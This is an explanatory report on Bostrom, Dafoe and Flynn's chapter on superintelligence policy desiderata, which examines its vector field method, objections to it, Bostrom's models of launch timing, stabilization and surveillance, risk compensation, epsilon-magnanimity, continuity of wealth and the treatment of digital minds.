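# Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's vector field approach to superintelligence policy

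## The paper and its method of directional policy advice

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach* (2020) is a book chapter by Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on how governments, companies and others should adjust their priorities, whatever those are to begin with, if machines far more intelligent than people are on the way. It does not try to settle which political values are right. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn arrive at twelve desiderata, which are desirable features of a policy, an outcome or a way of making decisions, and any of which may have to give way to another. They group the twelve under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

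All three authors belonged to the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom, a philosopher, founded and directed, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. In 2017, Dafoe was also an assistant professor of political science at Yale, where he studied the causes of war and peace.

The text began in 2016 as a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, which Bostrom and colleagues labelled version 3.4. They finished version 4.3 in 2018, and S. Matthew Liao published the chapter in his collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press), which went online in October 2020. The philosopher John Symons recalls in his *Review Essay* (2025) on the book that much of the collection grew out of a 2016 conference at New York University.

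Ben Pace's *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong, compares the paper's 2016 draft with its 2018 rewrite. The 2016 draft only alluded to the vector field, while the rewrite put it in the title and the opening argument. The rewrite also replaced a heading called "Mode", which had a single desideratum named "Responsibility and wisdom", with one called "Process", which had three. Pace wonders whether early readers had kept trying to turn the draft into a debate about which values to hold. The abstract also became more guarded. In 2016 Bostrom and colleagues wrote that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century"; two years later they called it a speculative prospect.

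### What the authors assume

Bostrom and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean general artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and could quickly transform technology and the economy. In their scenario, cheap machines can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early systems may build better ones, and the economy's growth rate may rise by several orders of magnitude. They also believe the transition to superintelligence carries existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

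Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn use "governance" in a wide sense that covers both the actions of states and the norms and arrangements that come from AI firms, investors, non-governmental organisations and anyone else with the power to shape outcomes. This breadth matters for an objection raised by a commenter on Pace's notes, who expected law to be nearly irrelevant because the threat of jail means little to a developer who foresees either utopia or extinction within five years, and because an inspector with a checklist cannot tell a safe project from a dangerous one. If that is right, it undermines policies that depend on courts and inspectors, but does much less damage to advice that a laboratory's management or a research funder could follow.

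Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume rather than predict that superintelligence will arrive this century, and ask what would follow. They invite readers who reject the assumption to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. A footnote cites two surveys of researchers, one by Vincent Müller and Bostrom and one by Katja Grace and colleagues. By the paper's summary, most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, with a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Those surveys are now out of date, since the respondents answered years before ChatGPT. By November 2026 some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, presented a series of newly shortened timelines alongside the views of many sceptics. Lee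 (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reported that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave 2050 as its median date for general AI in spring 2026, but Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found nearly all of them too slow.

Symons, writing in January 2025, thought that parts of the chapter arguably rest on "unrealistically optimistic predictions" of an imminent singularity. That complaint looks weaker now, and it was slightly misdirected even then, because the chapter makes no predictions. His defence of the chapter is more interesting. He suggests reading it as a "philosophical fable", a story that organises thinking about problems we already have, much as early modern philosophers used the state of nature. For example, if vast wealth would change what rich countries owe to poor ones, then ordinary growth presumably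 changes it a little too.

Pace made a similar observation. When he imagined living just before the industrial revolution, most of the chapter's worries about upheaval and redistribution came up there too. In his view, the technical details of AI matter most under efficiency and population, while the material on allocation and process would fit any technological revolution. Neither remark defeats a method built on "special circumstances", because Bostrom and colleagues define these loosely, as challenges or opportunities that are either unique to superintelligence or present there to an unusual degree. Since a difference of degree is enough, the advice should take hold gradually as the circumstances strengthen, without waiting for a machine that everyone agrees to call superintelligent.

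### From special circumstances to desiderata

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn roughly start from the aspiration for a future that is widely appealing, inclusive and considerate to all beings with interests, and they concede that this aspiration is vague. Even if everybody wants such a future, states, firms and individuals disagree about what it means and who should get what.

Bostrom and colleagues avoid two familiar ways of developing policy advice. The first is to defend one moral or political standard as better than its rivals and derive policy from it, as a utilitarian might after arguing for utilitarianism. The advice then depends on an argument that philosophers have not settled. The second is to assume a standard without defending it, work out what it implies, and perhaps repeat this for other standards. This produces a separate report for each ideology, but no advice for a group whose members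 hold different ones.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn first look for circumstances that would set the transition to superintelligence apart from ordinary policy-making. For each circumstance, they ask whether it makes some property of policy much more important than usual, and whether it does so for many different moral outlooks and private interests. If both are true, they call the property a desideratum. A desideratum is a reason to push policy in some direction from wherever a given actor would have put it in normal times.

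The name comes from mathematics, where a vector field attaches an arrow to every point of a space, as a weather map attaches a wind arrow to every town. Here the points are evaluative positions, and each arrow shows how the new circumstances should change the view of someone who holds that position. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say they mean this metaphorically, and they never estimate an arrow, but they do give a schema: however much emphasis X an actor thinks a goal deserves at present, there are circumstances Y under which the same actor should give it emphasis f_Y(X). The arrow at X is then f_Y(X) − X. The method is useful only if f is fairly simple.

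An example with numbers invented for this report illustrates the requirement. Three ideologies weight economic equality at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table applies three different rules to these weights, with the size of each shift in brackets.

| Emphasis today (X) | Add 0.1 | Floor of 0.2 | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 (+0.1) | 0.2 (+0.1) | 0.6 (+0.5) |
| 0.4 | 0.5 (+0.1) | 0.4 (0) | 0.2 (−0.2) |
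| 0.8 | 0.9 (+0.1) | 0.8 (0) | 0.9 (+0.1) |

Under the additive rule, all three ideologies should increase the weight they put on equality by the same amount. The gap between the extremes stays at 0.7. So the same advice about direction can apply to all three, even though they differ as much as before on how much weight equality should finally get.

The floor, by contrast, raises only the ideology that started at 0.1, so "everyone should care more about equality" would be false. It is still true, and useful to know, that nobody should care less and that no one should end up below 0.2. The ideology at 0.1 moves to 0.2 under either rule, so its adherents could tell which rule holds only by looking at other positions as well.

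The last column shows no pattern. Two ideologies move up and one moves down, and we can't use these results to predict where a fourth ideology that starts at 0.5 would end up. By contrast, the additive rule would move it to 0.6, and the floor would leave it at 0.5. We could state a function like the one in the last column only by listing its values one by one, and Bostrom and colleagues say that f would then be "nothing more than a lookup table". Analysts would have to return to one of the two routes that they chose not to take.

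Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also allow for a more complicated f. Circumstances might change what an actor should mean by economic equality, because some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others start to. This is harder to picture as arrows, because if the goal itself changes, the old and new weights are not on the same scale and one can't be subtracted from the other. The schema can still prompt us to ask how circumstances should affect the goal, but the word "directional" is less apt than in the numerical case.

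### A filter for advice that nobody wants

Besides a regular pattern, Bostrom and colleagues require each desideratum to pass what they call a basic universalizability criterion, meaning that the shift has to remain desirable when everyone makes it. In a footnote, they imagine circumstances that give actors A and B each a stronger reason than usual to harm the other. The pattern is regular, but it yields the recommendation that everyone should put more emphasis on attacking one another, which no actor would welcome as general advice.

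The filter excludes much of the advice a strategist might give about AI. "Move faster than your rivals" may be good advice for each developer alone, but it fails the filter. If all developers follow it, as in an arms race, their relative positions stay the same and they have less time for safety work.

The filter makes the list less neutral. The twelve desiderata leave out a defence ministry's reasons to arm, for example, even though those reasons might be real and growing. They cover what actors have reason to want from a common arrangement, which is narrower than what each has reason to do, so they are not a full account of any actor's interests. A purely selfish actor can still use the list, since selfish actors also negotiate and need to know which terms others could accept.

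### Other ways of staying neutral between values

Philosophers and lawyers had studied how people with conflicting moral views can agree long before anyone applied such work to AI. The best-known idea is political philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that in such a consensus, citizens with different worldviews all endorse the same core laws for their own reasons. A Catholic may support religious freedom because of the dignity of the person, while an atheist may support it on other grounds.

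Like the vector field, Rawls's consensus lets people keep their own reasons. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, both are closer to "convergence" views, which permit diverse and unshared reasons, than to "consensus" views, which require reasons that everyone shares or can at least access. But Rawls's consensus requires people to agree on a common set of basic laws, while the vector field requires only that they favor change in the same direction. Under the additive rule above, three ideologies accept the same shift without agreeing on any weight. Another difference is that Rawls's consensus doesn't depend on a change in circumstances.

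Rawls also addresses a narrower group. He writes for reasonable citizens, people willing to live by mutually acceptable terms even when doing so sets back their own interests, whereas Bostrom and colleagues also consider the private interests of influential actors. That makes their advice relevant to more people but possibly less durable. Rawls preferred an overlapping consensus to a *modus vivendi*, a settlement that rests on a balance of power, because such a settlement may collapse when power shifts. A firm that supports some desideratum out of self-interest might drop it once its position improves, and Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to cause upheaval of that kind.

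A closer parallel comes from law. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that judges and litigants often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper principles. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this idea to AI policy. They wanted scholars who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with scholars who worry about advanced future systems. For example, both groups could support the same rules on AI-enabled disinformation, one to protect public debate now and the other to keep society capable of sound decisions later. Stix and Maas reserve such agreements for cases where the theoretical dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent.

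The vector field is one level more general than an agreement of this sort, which ends in a particular policy. In a passage reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2004), Sunstein distinguishes agreement on particular outcomes from agreement on a mid-level principle, where people differ about both the theory behind the principle and its application to cases. The twelve desiderata look like mid-level principles. Almost anyone can endorse political stability during the transition, for example, and still disagree with others about why it matters and which laws would secure it.

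Stix and Maas consider that the worst place to stop, because agreement on vague mid-level principles can hide disagreement without producing any action. They advise tying every agreement to a concrete policy goal. They also warn that an agreement may prove brittle when conditions change, and that a stopgap agreement may cut short a debate that would have produced a better result. Brittleness is less of a worry for the vector field approach, which begins with an explicit analysis of a change in conditions. Vagueness is more of a worry, since Bostrom and colleagues concede that their desiderata are abstract and that concrete proposals need further research and would probably have to differ from actor to actor.

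### Objections to the method

The vector field approach depends on the claim that different ideologies agree on the direction of policy change, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn support this claim with arguments alone. They refer to widely shared preferences and to a wide range of actors and ethical views, but they do not survey either or check the claim against a list of ideologies.

In his notes, Pace took the remark about the lookup table to mean that the approach makes sense only if facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that the approach requires more than that, namely "a shared way in which facts matter". Someone who thinks mainly about material consumption and someone who thinks mainly about dignity and relationships may accept the same fact about superintelligence and draw barely related lessons from it. The commenter is right, because a fact can matter to everybody and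 still move some people up and others down with no regularity, as in the "No pattern" column of the table.

In the authors' defence, a survey would not test their claim, which concerns what people have reason to conclude about circumstances that few of them have thought through. An opinion poll would mostly record first reactions. Readers can also check each inference by putting in their own X and seeing whether the conclusion follows, and if one inference fails, the other desiderata are unaffected. The authors sometimes acknowledge that their arguments depend on values. For example, they address their case for sharing the benefits of AI to actors who judge outcomes partly by fairness, and that argument gives an actor with no such norm no reason to favour sharing.

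This defence is reasonable, but it covers some desiderata better than others. Hardly any outlook is indifferent to human extinction, but outlooks agree much less on how far existing holders of wealth and power should keep their positions. The obvious way to test the method would be to work through a dozen actual ideologies in turn. This is the second of the routes that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn set aside, and it would be a good test of their method even though it is a poor substitute for it.

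Directional advice also cannot settle which of two conflicting desiderata should take priority, because it doesn't specify how much the weight on each should change. As another illustration, suppose an actor weights speed and safety at 0.5 each and must choose between a fast project, which scores 1 on speed and 0 on safety, and a careful project with the opposite scores. At these weights the projects tie. If new circumstances raise the weights to 0.6 for speed and 0.9 for safety, the careful project wins, but if they raise them to 0.9 and 0.6, the fast one does. Both changes follow the same advice to care more about speed and more about safety, yet they lead to opposite decisions.

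Bostrom and colleagues could answer that they never offered to make the decision. They present the desiderata as criteria for judging proposals, and they expect each actor to add considerations of its own. Direction alone, without magnitudes, lets an actor reject a proposal that does worse than another on every desideratum and no better on anything else the actor cares about. It also implies that the twelve desiderata should gain weight relative to other considerations, so a policy carried over unchanged from ordinary times probably gives them too little. Both results are useful, but they don't settle the hard cases, because serious proposals for AI seldom beat one another on every count.

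The authors say repeatedly that their list of desiderata is incomplete, and Pace himself could not work out what share of the important ones they thought they had found, or why some were worth listing at so early a stage. His best guess was that Bostrom, who was setting up a policy group led by Dafoe, asked himself what his earlier book on superintelligence implied for policy and wrote down the obvious answers as a starting point.

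The list of twelve desiderata is still useful though incomplete, because each entry rests on its own argument and adding a thirteenth would not refute the others. Readers can use the list to find a fault in a proposal, such as a failure to provide for the people it puts at risk. But they cannot use it to establish that a proposal is good, because the proposal might violate a desideratum that is missing from the list.

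Pace nonetheless found the recommendations reasonable and simple, and meant that as praise. He said he accepted the framing partly because of Bostrom's record, without the further 30 to 100 hours of examination he might otherwise have wanted. Readers who do not place the same trust in that record will have to judge each desideratum by the argument that leads to it from the relevant circumstance.

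## How large the gains are and who gets them

Seven of the twelve desiderata concern wealth and other benefits. Four, grouped under efficiency, protect or enlarge the total, and three, grouped under allocation, deal with how people divide it. Bostrom and colleagues call an outcome inefficient if another possible outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Almost everyone favours efficiency in that sense even in ordinary times, so Bostrom and colleagues have to show why some kinds of it would matter much more than usual during a transition to superintelligence.

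### Speed, safety and order

The case for "expeditious progress" starts from the size of the opportunity, since a larger opportunity means a greater loss if it is squandered. With mature technology, self-replicating spacecraft could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, enough for roughly 10^35 human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe. People could also have much better health, longer lives and richer experiences. Under this desideratum, policy should make it very likely that people eventually develop safe superintelligence and put it to use, and progress should come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. Bostrom and colleagues leave the balance between these two aims to each actor's values.

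The case for "AI safety" rests on the claim that the risk of AI destroying humanity is plausibly not very small. Bostrom and colleagues would therefore judge a policy partly by how much good safety work it leads to. They want techniques that make superintelligence behave as intended without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance, and conditions that encourage developers to use them. Cost matters because developers racing each other will tend to skip expensive precautions.

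Such a race is one of several coordination failures that motivate "conditional stabilization", the desideratum that somebody takes drastic stabilizing measures in time if such a failure would otherwise end in catastrophe. Other examples are a "doomsday device" that is cheap to build once invented, and a race to the bottom in regulation, in which countries that protect digital workers lose business to countries that don't. Stabilization might require a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level), intensive global surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest milder preparation, such as solving more of today's global coordination problems for practice.

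The concern behind "non-turbulence" is that AI could change the world faster than governments can work out international norms, which typically takes years or decades. Old agreements might weaken, and legislators might rush through bad rules or see good ones go out of date. Bostrom and colleagues want political systems to keep order and adapt. That goal is in tension with developing AI quickly, as is safety, so it matters how widely people share the reasons for speed.

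### Faster for whom?

People who care mainly about those now alive have a strong reason to hurry, because most of us will die of ageing if superintelligence comes late. People who give equal weight to all future generations have hardly any reason to hurry. For them, a ten-year delay loses a minute fraction of a future that could last for billions of years, while each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing a hundredth of that future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. Both groups would choose the earlier date if the risk were the same, but they disagree when arriving sooner means more risk.

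Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from the first view. He adopts a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut their death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400 years left. If launching at once has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

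A second model allows for waiting. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40, and after a successful one at m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Then r is about 0.105, and t* is 0.67 years, or eight months. The table gives the best wait in other cases.

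| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research advances at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

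Bostrom then adds complications that overturn the basic model's results in some cases, although he says they only shift them. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching immediately. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops back to zero, and with moderate risk aversion about lifespan it is 4.4 years.

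In another model, safety research speeds up once developers have the real system to study. In most of his scenarios, Bostrom assumes that risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is often 1.3 years, which is when the assumed fast progress ends, so that figure reflects the assumption more than the rest of the model. A more robust conclusion is that a pause does more good when developers already have the system than years earlier, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

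In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and disown it when challenged. He also objects that the models measure well-being and mostly leave out people's preferences. Many people care about future generations, and he expects the average person to find the trade absurd even at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse.

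Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. He said the 1,400 years were only an illustration, and the 97% figure meant only that life expectancy rises at any risk below it, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that his earlier papers, which took the impersonal view, were even further from how governments make decisions. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

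These replies are reasonable for the models, which are conditional statements, but less convincing for the prose, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" unconditionally.

The most informative response came from a commenter who reran the second model with one change: people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this modest concern for posterity lengthens the best wait from eight months to 11 years, and those who wait can still expect about 1,000 years of life. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%.

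Advice to develop superintelligence faster is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. Even among selfish people, the old, sick and poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. But nearly all of these outlooks are compatible with rejecting delays that bring neither safety nor any other benefit.

### Stabilization and surveillance

Global surveillance is the most alarming of the stabilizing measures listed. The fullest argument for it is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In the paper's central thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might then have to ban nuclear physics research, or eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electric current.

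The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can do little to prevent crimes, the world can do little to solve its gravest coordination problems, and there are many actors with widely varying motives. According to *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

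Bostrom argues that general protection requires closing the gaps in both policing and global governance. Better policing would deal with the lone bomb-maker but not with a state whose vital interests lead it to defect from an agreement, while better global governance would deal with the state but not the bomb-maker. He concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* notes that critics often drop his qualifications. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, and in a passage the commenter quotes, he says the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

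Thierer (2023) rejects all solutions of this kind in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. He thinks global controls would fail because many countries would never give up AI capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He also asks whether such controls could create even bigger existential risks, since they could set nations against each other and deprive people of inventions that reduce other dangers. He calls mass surveillance regimes "unworkable and unwise" and prefers constant communication between governments and developers, along with informal norms and agreements.

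Thierer's alternative suits many problems but would fail against the glass-and-battery bomb, where one person who ignores the norms could cause a catastrophe. His doubts about feasibility also don't refute the desideratum, because the world may badly need a stabilizing regime even if nobody can build one.

His worry about new dangers is harder to answer, because only the use of drastic measures is conditional, not the preparation for them. A government can't set up worldwide monitoring in the week when somebody invents the device. It has to build much of the system beforehand, and whoever controls that system can abuse it whether or not the emergency comes. Bostrom and colleagues support this point in their discussion of allocation, where they say automated surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites and take a larger share of national output. Conditional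 stabilization is therefore a reason to look for ways of stabilizing the world quickly, and a stronger reason to prefer those that would be hard to misuse in the meantime, but it does not justify global surveillance today.

### Compensation for a risk nobody asked for

Bostrom and colleagues introduce "universal benefit" with the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a laboratory elsewhere creates superintelligence, she bears her share of the existential risk. This is a risk externality, a risk that one party's activity imposes on others who neither chose it nor are paid for it. They argue that fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. The same holds for everyone alive at the time of the transition, and for anyone else it could harm.

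They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle. Policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, in proportion to the probable harm. The usual alternative is to wait until harm occurs and have the culprit pay damages to the victims. That doesn't work if the victims are dead or the culprit can't pay, as would be the case after human extinction.

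A footnote adds the caveat that risky activities often benefit outsiders too. An inventor who has to pay for every risk but can't charge for those benefits will invent too little. Charging inventors for the harms alone may even produce worse incentives than ignoring both the harms and the benefits.

The principle also matters for the argument about speed. Bostrom's timing models assume that everyone gets the longer life. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Averaged over eight billion people, their extra 1,360 years each would add less than five hours to life expectancy, too little to justify taking a large risk.

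People can be compensated for a risk without having consented to it. Häggström argues that developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom's timing paper never mentions consent. Universal benefit doesn't secure consent either, since the girl in Azerbaijan is paid for a risk she had no chance to refuse.

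### Why a little generosity could be enough

Epsilon-magnanimity is named after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It concerns resource-satiable values, which can be almost fully satisfied with limited resources. In a very rich world, a tiny share of total resources could satisfy a wide range of these values.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that comes to $304 trillion a year. World GDP in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for local prices. The scheme would have cost 2.4 to 3.8 times world GDP, so no tax rate could have paid for it.

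If $304 trillion is only 5% of GDP, GDP must be 304 ÷ 0.05 = $6,080 trillion, or about $6 quadrillion. That is 75 times the 2017 figure at market rates and roughly 50 times the adjusted one. Six doublings multiply an economy by 64, which falls between the two. Over the past century, GDP per person doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take 210 years. Hanson has argued that after the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month, in which case six doublings would take between six months and six years.

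The calculation assumes a constant population, an assumption that could fail if digital minds can be copied. But if the calculation is even roughly right, a person who is lukewarm about basic income today has reason to support it more strongly in the future, because the benefit grows while the share of GDP needed to fund it shrinks. Once machines do most of the work, it also matters less if recipients stop working.

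The example of factory farming shows why it becomes so important to avoid zero generosity. In the example, a social planner cares mostly about consumers, who want cheap meat, and only slightly about animals. The planner permits factory farms while the country is poor. As the country gets richer, cheap meat matters less to consumers' welfare, and the planner eventually discourages the farms, which a planner who cared nothing for animals would never do.

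Some simple algebra, which is not in the chapter, shows the pattern. Let a ban cost consumers a fixed sum D, and let an extra dollar matter half as much each time GDP, Y, doubles. The loss of welfare is then proportional to D/Y. If the planner gives weight w to a benefit B for animals, the planner imposes the ban when wB > D/Y, or once Y exceeds D/(wB). If w is a hundred times smaller, the economy must be a hundred times larger, which takes fewer than seven more doublings. If w is zero, the planner never imposes the ban, however much the economy grows.

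The same reasoning applies to an extremely rich country that could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its GDP. An even chance that it gives 10% or nothing is worth fifty times as much on average as a guaranteed 0.1%, but it carries a 50% risk that the world's poor get nothing. Bostrom and colleagues therefore put more weight on minimizing the chance of zero altruism than on raising its expected amount. They say this could be achieved if many actors with different values each keep some influence, or if one extremely powerful actor is itself magnanimous.

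This does little for people with insatiable values. With a thousandth of the resources, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible gets about a thousandth as many. A related weakness in the algebra is that D, the cost of the ban, might not stay fixed. If it grew in step with GDP (Y), D/Y would never fall and the planner would never act.

Wealth also doesn't help values that other people actively oppose. Bostrom and colleagues limit the desideratum to values that meet little objection apart from their cost. This excludes many of the most bitter conflicts, such as one between a group that wants to practise its religion and another that wants to stamp it out. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that powerful people may have some altruism, but they also have other urges, including a wish to dominate, and a small amount of kindness may not outweigh them. Another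 commenter replied that the economic motive for servitude disappears once machines do everything better. That is true, but this change removes only motives that epsilon-magnanimity could already deal with.

### Continuity and the people who are already rich

Superintelligence could change the distribution of wealth and power in two ways. Concentration makes it more unequal, and in the extreme case one person or organization owns everything. Permutation makes people's future wealth and power less correlated with what they have now, so the rich may become poor and the poor rich. Bostrom and colleagues don't predict either, but they think extreme forms of both are more likely than in ordinary times. If machines replace labour, more income goes to owners of capital, who are fewer than wage earners. The first developer to succeed might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Rapid change could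 also ruin established firms and enrich a few people who made lucky bets, before investors can diversify. The "continuity" desideratum is that the transition should maintain order and make neither effect larger than necessary.

One argument for sharing the gains widely draws on a real-life version of Rawls's veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Nobody knows for sure who will create superintelligence, or when or where. Since most people value a first fortune much more than a second, nearly everyone would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes part of the gains. The same reasoning applies to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the expected number is one in both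 cases. Such bargains need institutions that last long enough to honour them.

They also have to come early, because insurance appeals less to someone who expects to win. By 2026 some of the uncertainty about who would win had gone. Bostrom wrote that it was unclear which developer was ahead, but when he discussed a neck-and-neck race, he named the United States and China. A villager in Azerbaijan can already be fairly sure that superintelligence won't be developed there.

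The case against permutation is weaker, and a footnote in the chapter shows why. Some permutations work like a lottery in which the rich hold more tickets, so that each person's expected wealth stays the same. In others, everyone puts their name in an urn, draws a name and takes over that person's position. If one person has $91 and nine have $1 each, everyone's expected wealth after the draw is $10. The rich person expects to lose $81, while each poor person has a 10% chance of getting $91 and otherwise still has $1, so the poor have nothing to lose unless the upheaval itself does damage.

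Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of permutation helps the poor at the expense of elites. They answer that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, not for a few poor people to swap places with the rich. This gives egalitarians a good reason not to seek permutation, but it gives a poor person no selfish reason to resist it. People of most outlooks can unite against concentration, but opposing permutation itself mainly serves those who are already well off, unless it comes with a social contract theory that protects existing holdings. Long lives would raise the stakes, since people who kept their capital through the transition might keep it for centuries.

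## Digital minds and the quality of decision-making

This report has so far considered gains from superintelligence for people who already exist or who will be born in the usual way. Advanced AI could also create digital minds with a claim to those gains. A digital mind runs on computer hardware, so its owner may be able to copy it, speed it up or pause it, and some such minds might matter morally for their own sake. Bostrom and colleagues derive two desiderata from this possibility. "Mind crime prevention" concerns how people treat digital minds, and "population policy" concerns how many they create. The last three desiderata, grouped under process, concern how to make such decisions.

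### Mind crime

Mind crime is computation that is morally wrong regardless of its effects on the outside world, for example because it mistreats a sentient digital mind. It could happen well before superintelligence. Most people believe that some animals are sentient, and an AI with similar capacities might have a similar moral status. Mind crime could also happen by accident. Developers routinely create and discard large numbers of agents when they train them by making them play against each other or try out many training settings. Nobody knows how sophisticated an agent must be to suffer.

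Bostrom and colleagues name four factors that make mind crime a special danger of advanced AI. One is novelty. Policymakers have never had to consider the welfare of software, and the idea may seem silly to them, as the first laws against animal cruelty did to many people at the time. Another is that digital minds can be invisible, because they run inside a processor and may have no face or voice to show distress.

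Someone who wanted to treat a digital mind well might not know how, because it is unclear what would count as mistreatment. A signal that would hurt an animal may be harmless to a mind built to interpret it differently. A humanlike mind may care about dignity, knowledge or political participation as well as pain. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think it may be possible to design an AI with human-level intelligence that has no interest in avoiding what we would call enslavement.

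The remaining factor is the number of digital minds. If they are cheap, more people will be able to mistreat them, and on a larger scale. A thousand minds that each ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through a combined 2,700 years or so of experience in a day. If something in their environment caused them pain and an inspector discovered it after a week, they would already have suffered for roughly 19,000 years between them.

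This argument gives people a reason to act even if they doubt that machines can be conscious, because the number of minds involved is so large. A 1% chance that a billion minds are suffering comes to ten million suffering minds on average. The argument gives no such reason to people who are certain that machines can't be conscious, or who don't care about suffering.

Some developers already act on such doubts. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, had suggested preserving early AI systems so that people could later compensate them for restrictions imposed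 for safety. Anthropic's policy costs little and keeps that option open. But it covers finished models, and most of the agents that worry Bostrom and colleagues would never become finished models.

Bostrom and Shulman accept that a law against mind crime would be hard to enforce without looking inside privately owned computers. They propose using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the hardware, report any crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. This would protect the owner's privacy better than a human inspector could, though the inspector's own view of the arrangement may also matter.

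### Copies and average income

Many rich countries let people have as many children as they like and support the children whose parents can't. This works because humans reproduce slowly. Suppose a country has an average annual income of $40,000, and nearly all its inhabitants are digital minds that produce nothing and double in number every day. After ten days, average income would be $39. Even if the economy doubled every month, the fastest growth Hanson considers, the average would be only about $49.

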